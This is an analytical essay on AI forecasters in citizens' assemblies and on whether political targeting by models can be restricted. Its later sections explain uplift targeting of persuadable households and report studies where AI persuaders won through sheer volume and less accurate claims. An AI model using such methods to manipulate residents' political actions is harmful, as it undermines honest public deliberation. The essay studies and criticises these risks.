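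| "My mother can't heat her flat as it is" | Will more than 8% of households be behind on their electricity bills at the end of 2030? | People who pay on time by sitting in the cold |
| "We had two power cuts last winter" | Will the average customer lose power for more than three hours in 2030? | Whether the same villages lose power every time |
| "There's nothing here for my kids" | Will the region's data centres have more than 500 permanent staff at the end of 2030? | Whether local people get the jobs |
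| "Nobody asked us" | None | Members discuss this without a forecast |

The member who raised each concern has to approve the question, and the third column stays attached to the answer, because otherwise people will gradually come to treat "arrears above 8%" as if it meant "hardship".

Between weekends, three AI forecasters answer every question under every option. They have to estimate what each option would itself change, which is harder for them than ordinary forecasting. For the chance of a steep rise in the average bill by 2030, they might give these answers:

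| Option | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 48% | 56% | 61% | 55% |
| Cap | 40% | 43% | 52% | 45% |
| Special tariff for data centres | 31% | 40% | 58% | 43% |

The averages for the cap and the tariff are almost the same, but the forecasters disagree far more about the tariff. Critics, one nominated by the developer and another by a tenants' group, now get a week to study the forecasters' reasons and sources. They find that Forecaster C expects some data centres to close within five years and leave households to pay for the new lines, while the other two assume that the data centres will stay.

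To address this, members ask what would happen if every data centre had to sign a 15-year contract. Forecaster C's answer falls from 58% to 41%, which lowers the average to about 37%. The staff also put the revised tariff to a fourth forecaster, not consulted before, in case the members have found a version that gets favourable forecasts only from the first three. In this example, the forecasts are most useful for finding and repairing a weakness in the plan.

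The members still have to decide. If the cap would prevent most of the new jobs, a member who puts jobs first may vote against it, and nothing in the table shows that she is wrong.

The region publishes all the forecasts on the day of the vote. Nobody can score them until 2031, and then only those for the option the region adopted, so the staff should add a dozen questions that can be answered sooner, such as whether the first developer will sign a 15-year contract by next June. A few members could meet once a year to review the results. If most of the expected demand fails to appear, they could ask the council to reopen the decision long before 2030.

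### Assemblies that used projections

The closest precedent to this example comes from Texas, where eight electricity companies held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 on how to meet future demand. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend with briefing papers and experts, and then survey them again. The Texas briefing papers compared the likely costs and pollution of coal, gas, wind and energy saving, and an advisory committee that included consumer and environmental groups checked them first. According to a 2003 report from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84% on average. The companies used the results in their plans and built wind farms, and in 1999 the state required more renewable power.

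This is encouraging, but nobody can tell how much of the change came from the projections rather than from a weekend of conversation. The companies also had a practical reason to pay attention, because the state's regulator required them to consult their customers.

Climate Assembly UK used projections more directly. Six committees of the House of Commons set it up to advise on how Britain should reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and 108 members met over six weekends in early 2020. The figures came largely from the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, whose chief executive was one of the assembly's four expert leads. On air travel, for example, members learned that passenger numbers might grow by 65% between 2018 and 2050 under existing policies. They also considered slower growth, and what each rate would require from new technology and from passengers. They settled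 on growth of 25–50%, depending on how quickly the technology improved.

The members sensibly used the projections as a range within which to judge fairness and risk. But only about a third of them studied travel in depth, because the organisers had divided the subject among three groups to cover it in time. The result also did not bind the government, since Parliament's committees had commissioned the assembly. In its 2022 aviation strategy, the government expected passenger numbers to grow by about 70% and declined to limit demand directly.

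The French Citizens' Convention on Climate had a more powerful sponsor but weaker modelling. President Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Technical experts roughly graded each set of measures for them by how much it would reduce emissions. Members had no model of the proposals' combined effect, so they couldn't tell whether the whole package would reach 40%.

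Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter". He rejected three of them within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and his government weakened others. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they rated it 3.3 out of 10 on average, and 2.5 on whether it would achieve the 40% cut.

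A forecast for the whole package would probably not have made Macron keep his promise, but each time the government weakened a measure, the members could have said how much further that left the country from the target. The official estimates came only once the bill was in preparation, and the government was responsible for them.

### The Odyssean process

Even good forecasters have been wrong about some of the things the region is uncertain about, such as the pace of AI development. Analysts call uncertainty "deep" when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which model to use. In these cases, they test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. Dutch planners have used such methods to prepare for floods decades ahead.

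The Odyssean Institute's *The Odyssean Process* proposes pairing this kind of modelling with a citizens' assembly. Experts first scan for trends and risks. They make estimates separately, compare and discuss them, and then revise and combine them. Modellers use these estimates to explore many possible futures. The assembly says which outcomes matter to it, examines how the options perform, and can ask the modellers to try something else.

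A small version for the region might have three futures, including a boom, in which demand from data centres grows faster than anyone planned for, and a bust, in which the developers leave and households pay for unused power lines. The table gives invented figures for the change in a household's yearly bill. An option's "regret" in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in that future.

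| Option | Boom | Steady growth | Bust | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | +$220 | −$40 | +$150 | $160 |
| Strict cap | +$60 | +$30 | +$20 | $70 |
| Special tariff | +$80 | −$10 | +$50 | $30 |

If members plan only for steady growth, having no cap looks best. The tariff is never the cheapest option, but it never costs over $30 more than the cheapest one.

Forecasts are still useful here because they show how confident members would need to be to make the riskier choice. If a boom and a bust are equally likely, having no cap gives the lowest average bill only when the probability of steady growth is above 80%. The strict cap is best below about 38%, and the tariff is best in between. Members therefore need to know whether the probability could reasonably be above 80%, rather than whether it is 55% or 65%, and AI forecasters are more likely to get the first of these right.

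The Odyssean Institute acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet combined all three parts of the approach. *Exploring novel approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk through policy*, the institute's request for funding, put the cost of a pilot at around £12,000 for the expert panel and £50,000 for the assembly. That is less than a tenth of what assemblies cost on average, so the pilot would have had to be much smaller or shorter than most. The institute has since begun its first full trial, on the risks of AI. Experts started work in February 2026, and a national assembly in Britain was due to finish in November. The institute doesn't appear to have published results, and its announcement doesn't mention AI forecasters.

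### AI tools that assemblies already use

Assemblies mostly use AI to help people talk to each other. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and software gave each of them a facilitator-checked summary of the day in their own language. In Camden, London, 41 residents chosen by lot discussed adult social care over three online sessions, as part of a €1 million trial. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that participants could hear but not see each other for part of the time, and that several would have preferred video.

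The best-studied tool is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. People vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. The procedure takes about 15 minutes.

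In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that people endorsed these statements more than ones by human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Several of the authors built the system, so independent tests would be welcome. The Habermas Machine predicts how participants will react to a sentence, but a drafting tool of this kind can't predict how a cap would affect bills.

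A more radical idea is to send AI agents to deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion, having an agent represent them, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part. But the other participants in the discussion were also AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would compare being represented by an agent with talking to other people face to face. In separate simulations, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence, which would reward whoever wrote the most aggressive instructions.

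A plan in the University of Manchester's *Foresight CHAI pilot workshop notes* (2025) may be the closest thing to a citizens' assembly with AI foresight. An AI system would scan for trends and causes that affect, for example, a city's path to net zero, and participants would then give its work a "reality check". The plan is for a workshop, though, and doesn't mention choosing participants by lot or scoring probabilities.

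### What forecasts do to people's judgement

Making forecasts may moderate people's politics. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019) studied forecasting tournaments, in which people must turn claims such as "this policy will be a disaster" into probabilities and then find out how accurate they were. Participants tended to become more moderate in their own political attitudes and to attribute more moderate attitudes to the other side. This is only indirect evidence about assemblies, because people who volunteer for forecasting tournaments are unusual and spend months making forecasts, while assembly members would mostly read other people's.

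Reading an AI system's forecasts can make people more accurate. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which people who used a language model as an assistant improved their forecasts by 23%. Both assistants tested helped, even though the researchers had deliberately made one overconfident and inclined to ignore base rates. This is good for accuracy but slightly worrying for an assembly, because it suggests that even an unsound adviser can make people feel and do better.

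AI forecasters have improved much since then, and human additions may now do more harm than good. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, mostly on tasks other than forecasting. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI alone was better, people tended to make its answers worse. If this holds for forecasts, members shouldn't vote on whether 45% ought to be 50%. They can contribute more by asking whether the forecast answers the right question and by pointing out facts the forecaster missed, such as a substation that everybody in the village knows is failing.

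People can also give a number too much weight simply because they saw it first. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimates were 25% and 45% respectively, even though the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Advice from a machine may have a similar effect. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed the human alternative.

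Anchoring is a particular problem for a group. Suppose that each member combines her own estimate with the forecast:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × forecast

where w is the weight she gives the forecast. Averaging the group's views reduces members' individual mistakes but not a mistake in the forecast, because everybody saw the same one. If w is 0.4 and the forecast is 10 percentage points too high, the group's average moves up by 4 points, whether the assembly has 60 members or 600.

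Showing several forecasts may not help if they come from the same language model. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list "correlation neglect" among the obstacles to good deliberation. People treat sources that share the same information as though they were independent, and become too confident.

As a simple precaution, members can write down their own estimate and reasons before they see anybody else's, so that they have something to compare the forecast with. Staff can show the separate forecasts before the average and say which ones use the same underlying model. They can also start by showing members some of the forecaster's past mistakes, so that the first error during the assembly doesn't come as a shock. In experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), making people think before they saw an AI system's advice made them rely less on the advice when it was wrong, although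 they liked the system less.

### Forecasts favour what people can measure

Pérez-Ortiz argues that predictions can close off alternatives by presenting the future as fixed, when governments should explore several futures and ask which are desirable. A prediction can even help bring about what it predicts. If an assembly hears that the developer has a 90% chance of winning permission, it may spend its time on the conditions of the permit and never discuss whether to refuse it.

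A question with a percentage attached also looks more serious than one without. The table of forecasts for the region doesn't address whether a valley should look like an industrial estate, so by the third weekend members could see that question as a minor point.

Members will make predictions even if nobody gives them a forecast. Someone will say that bills are bound to double, and with no forecast to check this against, the assembly may believe whoever sounds most certain. Conditional forecasts also present the future as dependent on a choice, rather than telling people what will happen.

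This reply is convincing within its scope, but it doesn't help the valley. The organisers could reserve as much time for concerns without a forecast as for those with one, and let people give evidence about them in person. They should also avoid forecasting the decision itself. In Yahaba, a small Japanese town, researchers asked some residents to discuss local policy as though they were living in 2060. Those residents tended to give more weight to long-term needs than the others. A region could hold a session like this before members see any probabilities.

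### Whoever frames the question steers the answer

Organisers and experts influence an assembly even when they try not to. British members could discuss how to reach net zero by 2050 but not whether to reach it sooner, because the date in their question came from existing law. An evaluation of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis suggested that the assembly's framing led members to focus more on cutting emissions than on adapting to a hotter climate, an emphasis that may have suited richer people better.

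Modelling can increase this influence because few members can check it. One reader of the Odyssean proposal pointed out that in older kinds of citizens' panel, an ordinary person can understand the whole process and notice if somebody manipulates it. If everything depends on one group of modellers, anyone who influences that group can neutralise the democratic part of the process.

Public bodies may be poorly prepared to prevent this. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that those who commission AI for deliberation mostly lack the staff to judge it. They write vague specifications, vendors interpret them as they like, and nobody uses the right to audit the system. He also warns against giving members different material according to their background or education, because people at the same table could end up with different facts.

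The Odyssean Institute replied that the public can deliberate before it hears from the experts, and that the assembly takes the final decision. This protects the members' values better than it protects their understanding of the options. The reader suggested having several teams of modellers or letting the assembly manage the modelling, and the region could do both fairly easily. It could let members request up to, for example, 200 forecasts on questions and options that the staff hadn't thought of, which would cost $1,600 at $8 each. An oversight group that includes the developer, the tenants and the utility could check the wording, as the Texan committees checked their briefing papers, and publish any objection it couldn't settle.

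Human experts also frame questions, and members can't ask them to quickly redo a projection with a different assumption. AI forecasts can be redone quickly, so they could reduce the experts' influence if members control some of the questions.

### Members may lose practice at deliberating

Chwalisz and colleagues, several of whom work for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies, argue that deliberation trains skills such as reasoning, listening and imagining alternatives, which they compare to muscles. In their view, a tool strengthens these skills if people can still do the work without it afterward, as with arithmetic after practice on an abacus, and weakens them otherwise. They cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading left people doing worse once the help was taken away.

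Forecasts are close to the uses of AI that worry them most. They object to asking a model what the future might look like and then deliberating about its answer, because this lets members skip the work of imagining and may narrow the possibilities while appearing to widen them. They consider even a tool that offers three distinct scenarios closer to an oracle than to an aid. They prefer models of complex systems that let members try a change and see how its effects might spread.

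Enríquez and colleagues admit that many of these tools haven't been tested in this way, and that they are often reasoning from what seems likely. The ten-minute experiment measured individual schoolwork, which is very different from 60 people arguing about a tariff. They usefully distinguish making information easier to get, which they support, from making the deliberation itself easier, which they think would remove much of its value. With a good forecast, members don't have to guess how many data centres went bankrupt elsewhere, but they still have to argue about who should bear the risk.

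Which of these happens depends on how the assembly is designed. If staff hand out a finished table, members may well just pick the option with the lowest number. If members had to propose the options, predict the results and explain any large difference between their own answer and the forecaster's, they would practise the skills that DemocracyNext wants to protect. An organiser could test this by giving members a new policy problem on the last day, without any AI, and comparing their reasoning with that of an assembly that had no forecasts. This would be more informative than asking members whether they found the forecasts helpful, but nobody seems to have done it.

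### Assemblies have little power

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to the enthusiasm for assemblies. They think the idea appeals to AI researchers because it promises "democracy without politics". In their account, people form their views and get results through lasting groups, such as parties, unions and churches, that compete and bargain with each other, whereas an assembly disbands after its last weekend. They consider it telling that Macron's assemblies, the best-known attempt to address public discontent this way, appear to have failed.

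One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, and 500 childcare centres. It helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate. Another is the argument over how to allocate kidneys for transplant in the United States. Doctors, patients and donors' families disagreed for a decade before reaching a compromise that most could accept. Tessler and colleagues also describe this case and estimate that the process took 20 years, which they call its only serious limitation. Farrell and Han think the length helped it work, because people who had to keep meeting came to understand each other.

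More accurate forecasts don't answer this objection. After the assembly has disbanded, the developer will still have its lawyers and its forecasts for the next application. But assemblies can succeed. In 2017 the South Korean government paused construction of two nuclear reactors and promised to respect the verdict of a panel of citizens. After 471 of them had deliberated, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, and the government, which had campaigned against nuclear power, finished them. An Irish assembly's recommendations on abortion led to the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban. In both cases the assembly informed a specific decision that somebody had already committed to taking. The French members, by contrast, produced 149 proposals, and the government was free to choose among them.

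Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement competition between organised groups, so the region should connect the two. The council could agree beforehand to vote on the assembly's recommendation within 60 days and to explain any departure from it, with a new forecast of how that would affect arrears and power cuts. Tenants' groups, unions and the local chamber of commerce could nominate critics and keep access to the forecasters after the assembly ends. When the developer returns in three years to ask for a shorter contract, the tenants' group can ask the forecasters the old question again and bring the answer to the hearing.

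## Can the use of models to target people be restricted?

Governments can restrict the use of targeting models, but this would protect residents less than one might hope. In experiments, language models persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring the message to each person adds little. The EU has unusually strict rules on political targeting, and their most visible effect so far is that Meta and Google no longer sell political advertising there. Most of this evidence is about AI persuasion or online advertising, and applies to AI forecasters only by analogy, because nobody seems to have tested one as a tool for choosing whom to target.

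### How a targeting model works

A simple campaign writes to the people who seem most likely to agree with it. This wastes money, because many of them would have helped anyway. A better targeting model estimates how much a message would change what each person does, which marketers call "uplift". For a person with characteristics x,

uplift(x) = P(acts | x, gets the message) − P(acts | x, doesn't get it)

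To estimate this, the campaign sends the message to a random half of a test group, and the model compares similar people who did and did not receive it.

*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) divides people into four groups by how they respond to a campaign's message. "Sure things" act with or without the message, "lost causes" never act, "persuadables" act only if they get it, and "do-not-disturbs" act only if they don't. The campaign wants to spend all its effort on the persuadables.

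Suppose the developer wants residents to write to the council against the cap on data-centre connections, and can afford to contact 10,000 of the region's 100,000 households. All the numbers here are invented. In 40% of households, a message from the developer raises the chance of writing to the council by 5 percentage points. In the rest it makes no difference, so the average effect is 2 percentage points.

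Households chosen at random: 10,000 × 2% = 200 people won over

Responsive households only: 10,000 × 5% = 500 people won over

If a less accurate model picked 10,000 households and 7,000 of them were responsive, the developer would win over 350 people. The model's advantage also depends on the developer being unable to contact every household. A developer that can reach all 100,000 wins over 2,000 people with or without a model. AI makes messages very cheap to produce, so it may make targeting less valuable.

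Even if messages were free, the developer would want to avoid the do-not-disturbs. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a 1998 experiment on 69 ways of getting people to vote in Connecticut. Canvassing in person worked best, and the other methods had less effect or backfired. A developer that expects its message to turn a household in favour of the cap will not send it to that household. Leaving such households out may harm deliberation more than a persuasive letter would, because the residents most likely to object could be the last to hear about the project.

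Fine distinctions between people need a lot of data. If the developer tests its message on 2,000 households, about 10% of which would write to the council anyway, its estimate of the message's effect in each half of the sample has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If it splits the sample into ten groups, the standard error rises above 4 points, which is almost as large as the effect it is looking for, so some groups will look persuadable by chance.

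### How much tailoring adds

A targeting model can also choose what to say to each person, and most of the experiments measure how well this works. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment that Ben Tappin and colleagues ran in 2022. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to watch one of many video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or to read only basic information. They used the results to train a model that matched ads to people, then tested it on another 5,000 people. The matched ads were up to 70% more persuasive than the single ad that worked best overall.

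Matching on one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching on up to four. The gain from matching also differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. Because the ads' effects are small, a 70% gain adds few percentage points. If the best single ad moves opinion by 2 points, the matched ads move it by 3.4.

Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a set of existing ones, but this hasn't made messages much more persuasive so far. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 6.20 for messages written without any personal data, a difference that could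 easily be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages were clearly less persuasive. One explanation is that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of each group, which put off real members.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained some on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt.

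Other results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, and that messages aimed at the wrong kind of person did worst. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports a small but consistent benefit from matching ads to personality, and estimates that this would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But it relied on people's ratings of how persuasive the ads were, which are weaker evidence than a measured change of mind. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, customised messages had no clear advantage over a single generic one.

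The experiments provide less evidence about choosing whom to contact, because the researchers talked to whoever signed up. In American general elections, campaign contact changes almost no votes on average. A rare exception occurs when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side spends heavily on finding persuadable voters. Targeting can also be used to discourage people from voting. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of average effects often miss what advertising does to particular groups. So the case for restricting targeting doesn't depend on whether tailored wording works.

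### What AI adds without targeting

A ban on targeting would leave AI with most of its persuasive power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people who could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI system than after an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity increased donations by less than 7 pence.

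The AI systems had instructions to provide information, not to exploit a profile of each person. They could still tailor their replies to whatever the person said, which a ban on profiles wouldn't prevent. Their main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

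The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These results shouldn't be exaggerated. The participants had agreed to take part, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few residents would spend that long talking to a developer's chatbot. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. But a developer needs the effect to last only until the council votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations can change what people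 do as well as what they think, so residents might well write to the council.

In the invented example, targeting raised the number of people won over from 200 to 500. If a conversation with AI has an average effect of 6%, 10,000 conversations with randomly chosen households would win over 600. The developer could obey a complete ban on targeting and still win over more people than it did with targeted letters. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results are consistent with this, since personalisation accounted for only about a twentieth of the total effect.

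Warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings beside ads matched to the viewer's personality, and the matched ads still had a persuasive advantage. A limit on how much an AI campaigner may write per minute might work better, given the result with the slowed-down AI, but it would also make the AI worse at answering residents' questions.

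### What the law restricts

The EU's main rule is Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the regulation's requirements. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political ads must have collected the data directly from the person and obtained separate, explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health, or target people who are more than a year below voting age. They must also keep records, assess the risks every year and explain the main logic of the targeting, including any use of AI.

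The definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence a legislative or regulatory process at any level. If the region were in the EU, the developer's online ads against the cap would probably count, and so would the tenants' group's ads in favour of it. The limits on targeting apply only online, though, so they wouldn't stop the developer from choosing which households to write to by post. (General data-protection law might.)

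The Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms, also applies to commercial advertising. It bars platforms from showing ads based on profiles that use sensitive data, and from showing children any ads based on profiles.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that deceive or manipulate people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A truthful letter sent at a well-chosen moment would almost certainly be legal. The act also lists AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. As Bressanelli and Bernardi note, this leaves out tools whose output the public never sees directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A model that only tells staff which doors to knock on might therefore avoid these duties, and a council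 vote about a cap is neither an election nor a referendum. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties until December 2027.

Personalised prices rely on similar predictions. A shop that can estimate how each customer will respond to a discount can offer it only to those who need persuading. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price. A similar New York law, enforced since November 2025, requires sellers to state next to the price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Neither law generally bans personalised pricing. Customers who see the notice can look elsewhere, but this is harder for a service like electricity, because a household can't easily choose another grid.

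### What AI companies forbid

AI companies also restrict political uses of their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic used to forbid all campaign and lobbying material, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. These policies go further than most laws, and a company can enforce them without waiting for a court.

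But a company can change its policy at any time, and it sees only what customers do on its own service. A developer could ask a commercial model for ten versions of a letter without mentioning the cap, then choose the recipients with an ordinary statistics program. The developer could also use an open model small enough to run on a laptop. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model of that size, which moved opinion by about 6 points, and had another model select its most persuasive replies. This raised the effect to about 9 points, which matched a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

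Company bans also give the companies power over public arguments. A company that decides which positions its model will argue for can favour one side even if everybody has equal access to the model. A region shouldn't rely on an AI company's policy in a dispute about data centres, because AI companies need data centres.

### What happened when Meta and Google left

Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the main rules took effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties" and complained that the law restricts how advertisers reach their audiences. Google also withdrew, saying that the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to identify such ads reliably at scale. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem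 Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, accuses the companies of choosing a ban out of calculation instead of complying. Both accounts may be partly true, since political ads were a small business for companies of that size and breaching the new duties could bring fines of up to 6% of annual turnover.

It isn't clear who lost most from the withdrawal. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reports that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD spent 2.75% of this but won about a fifth of the vote. The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the two large centrist parties about five times as much each. Who Targets Me, which monitors political ads, argues that the withdrawal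 therefore hurt the centre and probably helped shape the AfD's result in the Saxony-Anhalt election of September 2026.

The spending figures show who used the ads, but not whether any party lost votes without them. The AfD was already growing with hardly any paid advertising. Not every far-right party advertised so little, though. The reporter.gr piece *Οι νέοι κανόνες της ΕΕ για τις πολιτικές διαφημίσεις τίθενται σε ισχύ*, which summarises a Euronews article, says that the far-right Vlaams Belang accounted for a third of what Flemish parties spent on Facebook and Instagram ads, so it lost a lot of paid reach. The piece also suggests that smaller parties suffer more, which seems plausible because a new party has fewer followers to see its unpaid posts.

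Civic groups lost the ability to run some ads. *Werbung auf Instagram*, another netzpolitik.org article, describes how Meta blocked an ad from Deutsche Aidshilfe, a German HIV charity, that offered free red ribbons for World Aids Day. Meta also rejected the charity's video for people considering coming out. Meta's guidance allows an ad to announce that a civil-rights exhibition opens on Monday, but not to say that we must fight inequality. Under such a rule, the developer could probably still advertise jobs at its data centres, while the tenants' group couldn't run an ad saying that bills are unfair.

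Meanwhile, many political ads got through. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports that researchers searched for ads naming any of the 753 candidates in Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election and found at least 2,457 that Meta had let through. Many came from the candidates' official accounts, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Five anonymous campaigns spread false claims about candidates or polls just before the vote. The researchers found only one such advertiser on Google, which checked buyers' identities, whereas Meta mostly checked the ads' content. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports the same problem in Ireland, and says that Meta rejects the ads once somebody points them out.

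No regulator appears to have fined anyone yet for breaking the EU's new limits on political targeting. Data-protection authorities enforce these limits, and the board that coordinates the authorities was still preparing its guidance in spring 2026. National governments set the penalties. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, can impose penalties of no more than €1,000 a day for continuing violations, on top of any larger fine.

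Outsiders also know less about political ads than before. Google removed seven years of EU political ads from its public archive, and the replacement EU archive that the regulation requires didn't yet exist in May 2026. Who Targets Me thinks lawmakers should have required transparency and checks on advertisers without limiting targeting, because the platforms would then probably have stayed. This is hard to test, since both companies also objected to the broad definition, which a transparency-only law would have needed too.

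### Why a ban is hard to write and enforce

The same model can be used to forecast the effects of a policy and to target people. An AI forecaster that estimates how a cap would affect bills can also estimate how likely a retired nurse on a certain street is to write to the council if she gets a letter about jobs. Subtracting the likelihood that she would write without the letter gives an estimate of the letter's effect on her. A ban on models that can do this would also ban the public forecaster, so the law has to restrict particular questions or what people do with the answers.

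The use of a model is also hard to observe. Each household sees one letter and can't tell whether a model chose it. A regulator could ask residents to send in their letters and compare them, which would show that the developer says different things in different streets, but not why. The developer could reply that it wrote about jobs where unemployment is high, which people did long before targeting models existed.

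Proxies make targeting even harder to restrict. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes an experiment in which advertisers without any personality data reached people with particular personalities by using other information that tends to go with those traits. People clicked more on the ads that suited their personalities. Similarly, a rule against using political opinions would still let advertisers use people's postcodes, newspapers and hobbies, which often predict those opinions quite well.

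Rules about data can favour whoever already has the most. The EU lets campaigns use data they collected themselves with consent. The utility has a relationship with every household and could ask for consent on the next bill, while a new tenants' group starts with an empty list. Testing ads also favours large campaigns. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) studied 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. It was hard to predict which ads would work, so testing helped, but mostly for campaigns that could afford to show the winning ad widely. These campaigns could gain from experiments without profiling any individual voter.

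Civic groups target people for good reasons too. The kidney charity does it to win over legislators, and an HIV charity needs to reach the people most at risk. The EU regulation exempts newsletters that a non-profit sends to its members and subscribers, as long as the non-profit doesn't use personal data to decide who gets which message. This is a sensible line because it depends on how personal data is used rather than on the kind of organisation.

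Free-speech law limits how far a ban can go, especially in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court objected partly because the law let other people use the same records for other purposes. A ban on using household data for political letters would face a similar challenge, and courts protect political speech more strongly than sales pitches. Rules that restrict a channel regardless of the message have held up better in court. In 2020 the Court left in place a ban on most automated calls to mobile phones, including political ones, and struck down an exception for calls to collect government debts.

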